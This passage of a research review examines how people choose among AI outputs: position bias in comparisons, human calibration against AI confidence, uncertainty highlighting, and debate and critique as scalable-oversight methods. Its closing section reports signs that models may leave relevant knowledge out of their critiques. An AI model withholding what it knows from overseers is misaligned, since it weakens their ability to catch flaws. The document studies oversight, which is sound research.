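These experiments are among the more favourable for selection, in large part because of their tasks. A label is only a word or two long, so reading three takes almost no time. People can also often recognise an answer they couldn't have produced. Ding and colleagues give the example of an amateur who can't name a plant but can compare it with pictures of the few species on a list. And because the set of possible labels is fixed, a system can always raise coverage to 100% by listing them all.

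Code shares some of these advantages. A programmer can test a function instead of judging it by reading it, although tests miss some faults. But no list can include every possible function, so even a very long list may not contain a correct one.

Long texts have the fewest of these advantages. They take time to read and check, and they seldom have a single right answer. To set a conformal threshold for summaries, someone would first have to decide what counts as an acceptable summary and judge many examples.

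A person can check a plan against a budget or a deadline, but often can't tell whether it will work until somebody carries it out. If an AI agent chooses its actions one at a time from a list, a system could narrow the list, as in the wildfire game. That method needs separate, countable actions. The AI also learned to score those actions in a game that counted every lost tile, and few real plans come with a similar score.

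The signal from the length of a list would be harder to reproduce. Like the fixed lists in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, a coding tool that always returns four versions gives the same number however hard the request is. To vary the number usefully, the tool would need a score that separates acceptable drafts from unacceptable ones, and its developers would have to recheck that score whenever the model or the requests changed. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez left applying their approach to language models for future work.

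Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial also saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how far to trust the lists. People choosing among AI outputs seldom have this advantage.

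## Experiments that change the order of the options

People may favour whichever candidate a tool lists first. Researchers check for this with a swap test, in which they show somebody candidates A and B with A first, later show the same pair with B first, and compare the two choices. A person who chooses by position rather than content picks A once and B once.

### What a swap test measures

Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs in both orders and may not declare a tie.

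| | Same candidate both times | First-shown both times | Second-shown both times | Share of all verdicts for the first-shown | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 52.5% | 5% |
| Rater 2 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 52.5% | 55% |

Both raters favour the first-shown candidate by 5 percentage points, 52.5% to 47.5%. But changing the order changes the verdict on 5 of Rater 1's pairs and 55 of Rater 2's. If F is the share of pairs on which a rater picks the first-shown candidate both times, and L the share on which they pick the last-shown both times, then

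average tilt = F − L

reversal rate = F + L

A rater with a small tilt toward one position can therefore still reverse many verdicts when the order is swapped. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a paper on AI judges, accordingly measures both how often a verdict survives the swap and what share of the reversed pairs favour the first-shown item. That share is 100% for Rater 1 and 55% for Rater 2. If raters may declare ties, researchers also have to decide how to count a pair that gets a tie in one order and a preference in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts these pairs separately from strict reversals.

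A rater who picks a different response after the order is swapped may be inconsistent rather than influenced by position. Someone who tossed a coin each time would change their verdict on about half the pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A good swap test would therefore also repeat some pairs in the original order. If a rater changed their verdict on 30% of those pairs and 35% of the swapped ones, position would account for only about five percentage points.

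Few studies show people the same pair in both orders, partly because people may remember their first answer. *FiRE* (2026), a paper on judging translations, tested AI judges for position bias but not its human annotators, who might have recognised a repeated pair and given the same verdict again. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing each order to a different, randomly chosen group. If 60% of people choose A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, position changes the choice of at least 10% of people. The share could be higher, because some people may favour whichever option comes second, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

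### What happens when people compare two answers

The human results differ in both size and direction. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had several paid annotators compare each pair of responses. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. Most of that difference, 3.7 points, came from pairs in which one response was only slightly better. The study did not swap the order of the responses, so the second responses may have been better. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written more of them. Even if position caused the whole difference, the reversal rate could be far higher than 5%, as the example above shows.

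In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare answers from 30 models. They repeated a tenth of the pairs, about 1,970, with the answers in the reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Annotators spent about five minutes on each item and recorded a spoken reason for their verdict, which probably discouraged careless choices. The models also varied widely in quality, so many pairs must have been easy to judge.

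In that study, three people judged each pair and the majority decided, which makes the verdicts more consistent than one person's would be. If each person picks the better answer with probability 0.87, independently each time, one person's verdicts on a repeated pair would match 77% of the time, and the majority's would match 91%. The high consistency is reassuring for anyone who uses panels, but it is weaker evidence about a person choosing alone.

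Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested 75 people on 750 pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. They counted how often people chose the first answer both times and how often they chose the last answer both times. The larger share, which they reported, was 20%. Random choice would give about 25% for each, so by the study's own standard people showed no order bias. That standard is lenient, because a perfectly consistent judge would score zero. A larger share of 20% means that people switched answers on between 20% and 40% of pairs when the order changed. The figure doesn't separate the effect of position from indecision.

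Different groups may favour different positions. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) presented every pair of answers in both orders across 5,280 comparisons. Crowd workers tended to prefer the first answer, although the paper calls this preference notable in one place and almost absent in another. Experts tended to prefer the second, but they judged only 200 of the comparisons, so chance could explain some of the difference.

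The most recent human test most closely resembles choosing among several attempts by one model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, the verdicts in the two orders conflicted for 14.5% of pairs. When all the answers came from a single capable model, 33.2% conflicted. The researchers gave the two orders to different students so that no one would remember a pair. The rates therefore include ordinary disagreement between people as well as order effects, and don't show how many verdicts changed because of position.

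These results give little support to the idea that people generally prefer the first answer when they compare two carefully. They do suggest that verdicts are less stable when the answers are close in quality, so position could matter more in those cases. However, all five studies used pairs, and someone offered ten answers may never read the last few.

### Taking the first one that will do

One reason people favour the first candidate is habit. A programmer with four versions of a function might read from the top and stop at the first that looks sound. If the versions are in random order, this programmer is no more likely to end up with a hidden flaw than one who picks at random among all the versions that look sound, because a hidden flaw doesn't affect a version's place in the order.

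A programmer who stops at a version without a check for empty lists loses the benefit of comparison, because they never see that the other three have one. Stopping early is more dangerous when the order is related to the flaw. If a tool always listed the shortest version first, and that version lacked the check, the programmer would take the faulty function every time they failed to notice the problem.

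### Believing that the list is ranked

People may also choose the first item because they think someone has put the best one there, as they have learned to expect from search engines. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, tracked the eyes of college students as they searched with Google, and secretly rearranged the results for some of them. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries under those links were less relevant. Students who got the worse order examined the results more closely, but still found what they were looking for less often.

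Trusting a ranking can be sensible. Suppose a tool lists the best of four candidates first in half of cases. A person who can't tell which candidate is best will get it 50% of the time by taking the first, and 25% of the time by picking at random. Shuffling the list without telling this person would halve their success rate. The problem arises when people assume that a list is ranked when it isn't, as a programmer might with a coding tool that lists its attempts in the order they finished.

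To distinguish this belief from habit, an experimenter could tell half the participants that the order is random. Those who understood this and still favoured the first item would be acting out of habit or anchoring on what they read first. The Google experiment didn't include this comparison, so belief and habit may both have contributed to its results. The same applies to the clinicians who often chose the top diagnosis on an AI's list.

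### Do early impressions carry over?

Order can also matter from one decision to the next. Someone who sees good AI answers at first might stop checking, while someone who sees several early mistakes might distrust everything that follows. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant said whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the values by hand and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models make.

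The first three values were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then judged the same seven more values in random order, three correct and four wrong. The early values did not meaningfully affect how accurately people judged the later ones, how many errors they missed or how many correct values they rejected.

This result is good evidence against a large effect in short tasks of this kind, but it has several possible explanations. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have judged each value afresh, or may have already held opinions of AI that three examples couldn't change. Some people may also have missed the early errors, and so had no reason to trust the AI less. People also have much longer to form an impression of a tool they use every day. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues, which the paper cites, did find that people relied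 on a system more and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

Making it harder to object had a clearer effect. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors. Tracking accuracy alone would therefore hide the increase in missed errors. Choosing among AI outputs may create a similar imbalance, because accepting one takes a single click while rejecting them all means starting again.

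Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. But the task favoured sceptics because four of the seven values were wrong, so rejecting every value would have scored 57% and accepting every value 43%. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same scepticism might have lowered accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

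Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules.

### When shuffling is enough

The first candidate probably has the greatest advantage when people are in a hurry, believe the list is ranked, or can't easily check the content. The evidence for ranked lists is the most direct, because the Google experiment reordered the results. For hurried choices, Beck and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues showing that people anchor more on an AI's suggestion when time is short, though that work concerned a single suggestion rather than the first in a list. The evidence for hard-to-check content is indirect. The tilt in Wang and colleagues' data was concentrated in slight preferences, and the students in Feng and colleagues' study gave more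 conflicting judgments when the answers were similar.

The usual remedy is to randomise the order, which works well for measuring an average. Suppose a company compares models A and B using raters who judge 80% of pairs on content and choose the first answer shown in the other 20%. When they judge on content, they prefer A 60% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 68% of comparisons, and if it always comes second, it wins 48% and looks like the worse model. With a random order it wins 58%, so the company correctly concludes that A is better. This is slightly closer to 50% than the raters' real preference, because a fifth of the verdicts contain no information about quality. Watts and colleagues used a similar safeguard, with each model supplying the first and second answers equally often.

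Randomising the order helps much less with a single decision. In the example, position still determines one verdict in five, and shuffling only makes it unpredictable which candidate benefits. This hardly matters to a company averaging thousands of ratings, because the errors mostly cancel out. But a doctor choosing a diagnosis for one patient sees the options in one order, and errors in other patients' cases don't correct an error in this one. Shuffling would also hide any useful information in the AI's ranking, unless the doctor could see the ranking after making a first choice.

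For an important decision, two people could judge the candidates independently in opposite orders. If both tend to favour the first item, that bias pushes them towards different candidates, so a disagreement is a reason to look again. If they agree, position is less likely to have determined the choice, though both may have missed the same flaw. This doubles the work, and about a third of decisions would need another look if the pairs were as close as the harder ones in Feng and colleagues' study.

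## Whether people know when they have chosen badly

Having two people judge every set of candidates is expensive, so the person who made a pick usually decides whether it needs a second look, based on how sure they feel. A programmer who is sure of a function will use it, while one with doubts may test it, ask for new candidates or reject them all. These safeguards fail if people feel just as sure of their bad picks as of their good ones.

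### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a programmer is well calibrated, about 80% of the picks they are 80% sure of will be sound. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Suppose three programmers each choose a function ten times, and each picks a sound one six times.

| Programmer | Stated confidence | Picks | Sound picks | Share sound |
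|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Ben | 95% | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Ben | 85% | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Cara | 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Cara | 40% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, because she is equally sure of her good and bad picks. Ben discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every pick he is 85% sure of is faulty. Cara is perfectly calibrated and discriminates moderately well. In practice, ten picks are far too few to measure calibration, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that 100 or more are often needed.

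The Brier score measures both abilities at once. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Ann scores 0.24, Ben 0.29 and Cara 0.20. If p is the share of picks that are right, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + p(1 − p)

The last part is 0.24 for all three programmers. Ann's calibration error and discrimination are both zero. Ben has a calibration error of 0.29 and the maximum possible discrimination, 0.24. Cara has no calibration error and a discrimination of 0.04. Ben has the worst score of the three even though his confidence is the most informative.

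Many experiments instead measure discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, Ann's AUC is 0.5, Cara's is 0.71 and Ben's is 1.

### Deciding what to check

Suppose that testing a function takes 6 minutes and always reveals a fault, while a fault that gets through adds 20 minutes of work later. Testing is then worthwhile whenever confidence that the function is correct is below 70%. Ann tests all ten functions, which takes 60 minutes. Cara tests the five she is less sure of and lets one fault through, for a total of 50 minutes. Ben tests nothing and loses 80 minutes to his four faults.

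If Ben learned that the functions he is "85% sure" about are more likely to be faulty, he would test only those four, which would take 24 minutes. No such adjustment could help Ann, because her confidence is unrelated to which of her picks are faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) draws the same contrast for AI systems. Developers can often correct a model's calibration after training, but improving its discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

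Confidence may be an especially poor guide to shared flaws, since Tsuchiya and Baba found that people grew more confident when AI advisers agreed.

### What people infer from an explanation

People often judge an AI's answer by the explanation that comes with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), using 301 people and three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants read each answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the probability the model assigned to the answer.

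The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. Participants' estimates also matched the models' accuracy less closely than the models' own probabilities did, which the researchers call the calibration gap. On the exam questions, this gap arose mainly because people overestimated the models. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people's estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they thought they knew the subject well.

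The choice of questions may have made people overestimate the models' accuracy by more than they otherwise would. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to a more reliable chatbot would expect higher accuracy. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

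Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In further experiments, the researchers compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare answers with a statement of certainty. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers. Someone choosing among research summaries may likewise feel surest of the longest one without being any better at spotting its errors.

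Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases in which this wording matched the model's own probability, both gaps narrowed. This analysis simulated a system whose wording was consistently reliable, but no participant used such a system. People who used one might learn to rely on its wording more.

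Knowing which answers were doubtful did not help participants give better ones. On the exam questions, they also chose their own answer after reading the model's, and they were no more accurate when the model's wording matched its confidence. Across all the exam experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Doubt is more useful to people who can look things up or ask for new answers.

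### Marking the doubtful parts

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, with 90 people, a search tool based on a language model often gave a wrong figure in the last comparison. In that comparison, 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine. Yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable. The paper also shows that a warning can help a lot when people are able to act on it.

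In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green. In the comparison designed to mislead, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours.

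The colours helped mostly by prompting people to search again. Among people who began that comparison by asking the tool for the complete answer, 15 of 31 with coloured text asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. But searching again was an unusually easy way to fix the error, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in that comparison.

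A newer test found no such benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

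None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When each step had a score, people opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%. The researchers suggest that these scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere, although the display was meant to encourage caution.

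The quality of the warnings probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. In the car comparison, the red marks often highlighted a false number. Villavicencio and colleagues used whatever scores the methods produced, and note that such scores are often overconfident when the answer is wrong. They also calculated uncertainty differently for each display, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail or the calculation method changed people's behaviour.

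### Confidence in oneself

A person's confidence in a pick depends partly on how well they think they can judge it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. On average, they solved 13 and thought they had solved 16.5. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the participants, it did no better than chance.

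People who reported more technical understanding of AI were slightly worse at estimating their own scores. A second study, with 452 people and a financial reward for accurate self-assessment, found the same overall pattern.

High self-confidence is sometimes justified. In the medical experiment, participants rated their confidence at about 4.2 out of 5 for their own final answers and 3.4 for the AI's. They were right about 64% of the time and the AI 50%, so they had reason to trust their own answers more.

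An AI's displayed confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict strangers' incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was well calibrated: it was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of 80%. People were right about 64% of the time without it. Their self-confidence moved closer to the AI's confidence when they worked with it, and stayed closer when they worked alone again.

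Most participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so their calibration worsened as they moved closer to the AI's 80% confidence. That level suited the AI's accuracy but not theirs. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right weakened this shift, which was no longer significant in the third round.

The effect on discrimination is less clear. Li and colleagues found that a weak correlation between people's self-confidence and their accuracy disappeared once they had worked with the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that AI advice left this relationship unchanged. In that study, people who were more confident before a task gave more complete answers, but confidence afterwards, which is what matters in deciding whether to check a pick, was unrelated to how complete the answers were.

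If people's confidence moves towards an AI's, an AI that displays less confidence might improve their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested this with 300 novices, who judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 images, learning the right answer after each, then judged 100 more, seeing an AI's verdict after each. Finally, they took a test alone. The AI was correct about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts.

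Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated: the calibration error in their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, and no group clearly gained more discrimination than another. People had apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to be less certain about. A programmer with the same training would test more functions without getting better at choosing which ones to test. The test came right after the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

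### Confidence in the AI

The white blood cell study cites earlier research in which telling people whether they were right did not improve the calibration of their own judgements. Feedback seems to work better for learning to interpret an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle, each with a confidence score. The puzzle had no solution, so the score was the only clue to whether the AI would be marked right. Participants guessed whether the AI was right, learned the outcome, and repeated this 50 times.

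| AI's displayed confidence | Accuracy of guesses, first 10 rounds | Accuracy of guesses, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. But 44% of the people who saw reversed confidence scores failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

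The scores in this experiment were much more informative than those of real models. The formula that generated them gives an AUC of about 0.998, except in the reversed condition, compared with the 0.75 to 0.78 that Steyvers and colleagues measured for language models. Participants also learned the outcome every time, which people choosing among AI outputs rarely do.

People who notice that an AI is overconfident can also come to trust everything it produces less. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most people who were helped to judge an AI's calibration recognised when its confidence was too high or too low. When it was too high, they had less trust in its confidence scores, its predictions and its overall ability. That could lead them to reject good answers as well as bad ones.

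A confidence score with no discrimination is entirely uninformative, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out, so no amount of practice can make it useful. Discrimination can matter more than accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers derive a formula for how often a person is right if they follow the AI only when its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would be right 76% of the time with an AI that is right 75% of the time and has an AUC of 0.6, but 79% of the time with an AI that is right 70% of the time and has an AUC of 0.8.

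A score with good discrimination may still not help much in choosing among candidates. Steyvers and colleagues calculated their AUCs across answers to different questions, so the AUCs may partly reflect an ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, as with the bug-fix scorer that Iyengar analysed. A programmer could use such a score to see that a request is difficult and that every candidate needs testing, but not to decide which of the four to pick.

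## Experiments in which AIs argue for or criticise the candidates

An argument can point to the mistake in a candidate, while a confidence score can only warn people that there may be one. In debate, two AI systems defend rival answers, and a person reads both sides and picks an answer. If the rival answers were two versions of the averaging function, one debater could praise the short version for its simplicity, and the other could object that it crashes on an empty list. The programmer could then check that claim without having to think of empty lists on their own.

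Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The idea rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would put a debater with the wrong answer at a disadvantage. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Researchers typically assign the consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so a person who always trusts the consultant chooses correctly 50% of the time.

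### Early experiments with hidden texts

Early results were mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) then hid the text from the judges but let the debaters use it, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that this arrangement helped both people and weaker AI judges, and that more persuasive debaters helped more. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used only AI judges, found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

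Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from the debaters fetching evidence rather than from the judges evaluating answers better. Someone choosing among research summaries without reading the sources is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the text, and might gain from genuine quotations. A programmer who can already see all the code instead needs someone to point out what the code does wrong.

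### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, in five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Each copy wrote three contributions of up to 100 words.

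In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. Its defender cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that research had shown such flights weren't viable, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. In the consultancy experiment, participants questioned a single copy of the model, which defended either the true or the false statement.

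| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

People who read a debate often gave up wrong answers and seldom gave up right ones. People who talked to a consultant gave up right answers about as often as wrong ones, yet their confidence rose more than that of the debate readers.

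Guessing alone could account for more than half of the rise to 57.6%. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They also wrote the false statements to fit those beliefs, which helps explain why the debate group started below 50%. If the debate had only made everyone forget their opinion and guess, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The pattern of switches is evidence against pure guessing, but 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than chance, because the margin of error runs from about 47% to 67%.

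Participants who started with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but stayed below 50%. Those who started with the true belief went from 62% to 70%. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by only nine points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size, so the main evidence for debate is how people changed their minds.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not significantly better than chance. The participants could not look anything up, and no subject experts had verified the statements, so the experiments are a limited guide to how debate would work on hard professional tasks.

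### Panels of judges

Several judges may do better than one. To test this, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 individual judgements they had already collected into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority in a group was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes from more confident judges counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% is clearly better than a coin toss, but weighting the votes raised the number of correct groups after the debate by only two out of 72.

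If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

Majority voting raises accuracy when the voters are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. If three people vote independently, the majority is right with probability 0.65 when each person is right with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.41 when each is right with probability 0.44. With weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with the true general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for groups in which most had started with the false belief. A panel therefore offers little protection against a misconception that most of its members share.

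Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When people instead discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that was not statistically significant.

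People's confidence may be a better way to decide which of their judgements to accept. After debates, judgements that people made with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, but these were only 28% of all judgements, and the rest would need another check.

### Doing better than simply following the AI

Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because always trusting the consultant is no more accurate than tossing a coin. Outside such experiments, an AI usually gives the answer it rates as most likely to be right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a person who accepts every answer without reading it will be too. Researchers call this stricter baseline open consultancy, because the AI chooses which answer to defend. An oversight method that does worse than this baseline makes the final answers less accurate, even if people do much better with the method than they would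 alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Participants knew the model was usually right, and the researchers had arranged for it to be right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Everyone could then question the model freely.

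People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, below the model's 75%. Those who had read arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit in the planned tests. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

Each participant faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, for a total of 192. People ended up right on 72 of them, or 37.5%. The overall score of 71% implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly and rejected its answer on the other 18%. Not all 72 successes were due to good oversight, because in 20 of them the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer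 together from what it told them, or both.

Suppose an AI's accuracy is a, people correct a share c of its wrong answers, and they spoil a share s of its right ones. They do better than simply following the AI if

(1 − a) × c > a × s

The more accurate the AI is, the larger c (the share of its errors that people correct) must be relative to s (the share of its right answers that they spoil) for their choices to improve on its accuracy. When the AI is right 75% of the time, c must be more than three times s, but in this study it was only about twice s. When the AI is right 95% of the time, c must be more than nineteen times s, so people who corrected 37.5% of its errors could spoil only about 2% of its right answers.

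This calculation treats all errors as equally costly, so a useful experiment reports accuracy when the AI is wrong as well as overall accuracy.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had seemed more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one turn. The participants' success may therefore have come partly from answering for themselves when they knew the subject and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy can do better than always following the AI, even if people have no skill at judging its arguments, but it works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

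### Research that strengthens belief in a wrong answer

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and allowed them to search the web. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates again. Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

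The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

On average, people also became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Paying one group an extra $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. They suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For instance, a wrong answer about Lojban might translate most of a sentence correctly, and each part that a participant confirmed would make the conclusion look sounder.

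Ten other people answered the same questions with a web search and no AI. They were right 73% of the time, so having the AI's answer as well as the web seems to have added little. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so the comparison can't show how much seeing the AI's answer first distorted the research.

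Someone who picks a candidate and then looks for evidence about it may be open to the same bias. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the bias could arise even when people only guess which answer the AI favours. If so, a tool that recommends one candidate before a debate could weaken the debate, because the judge would no longer start neutral.

### Critiques of a single candidate

An AI can also criticise a candidate without defending a rival. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that human writers had planted to mislead readers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws "much more often". Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but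 their own summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models may leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques, so a critique that mentions no flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

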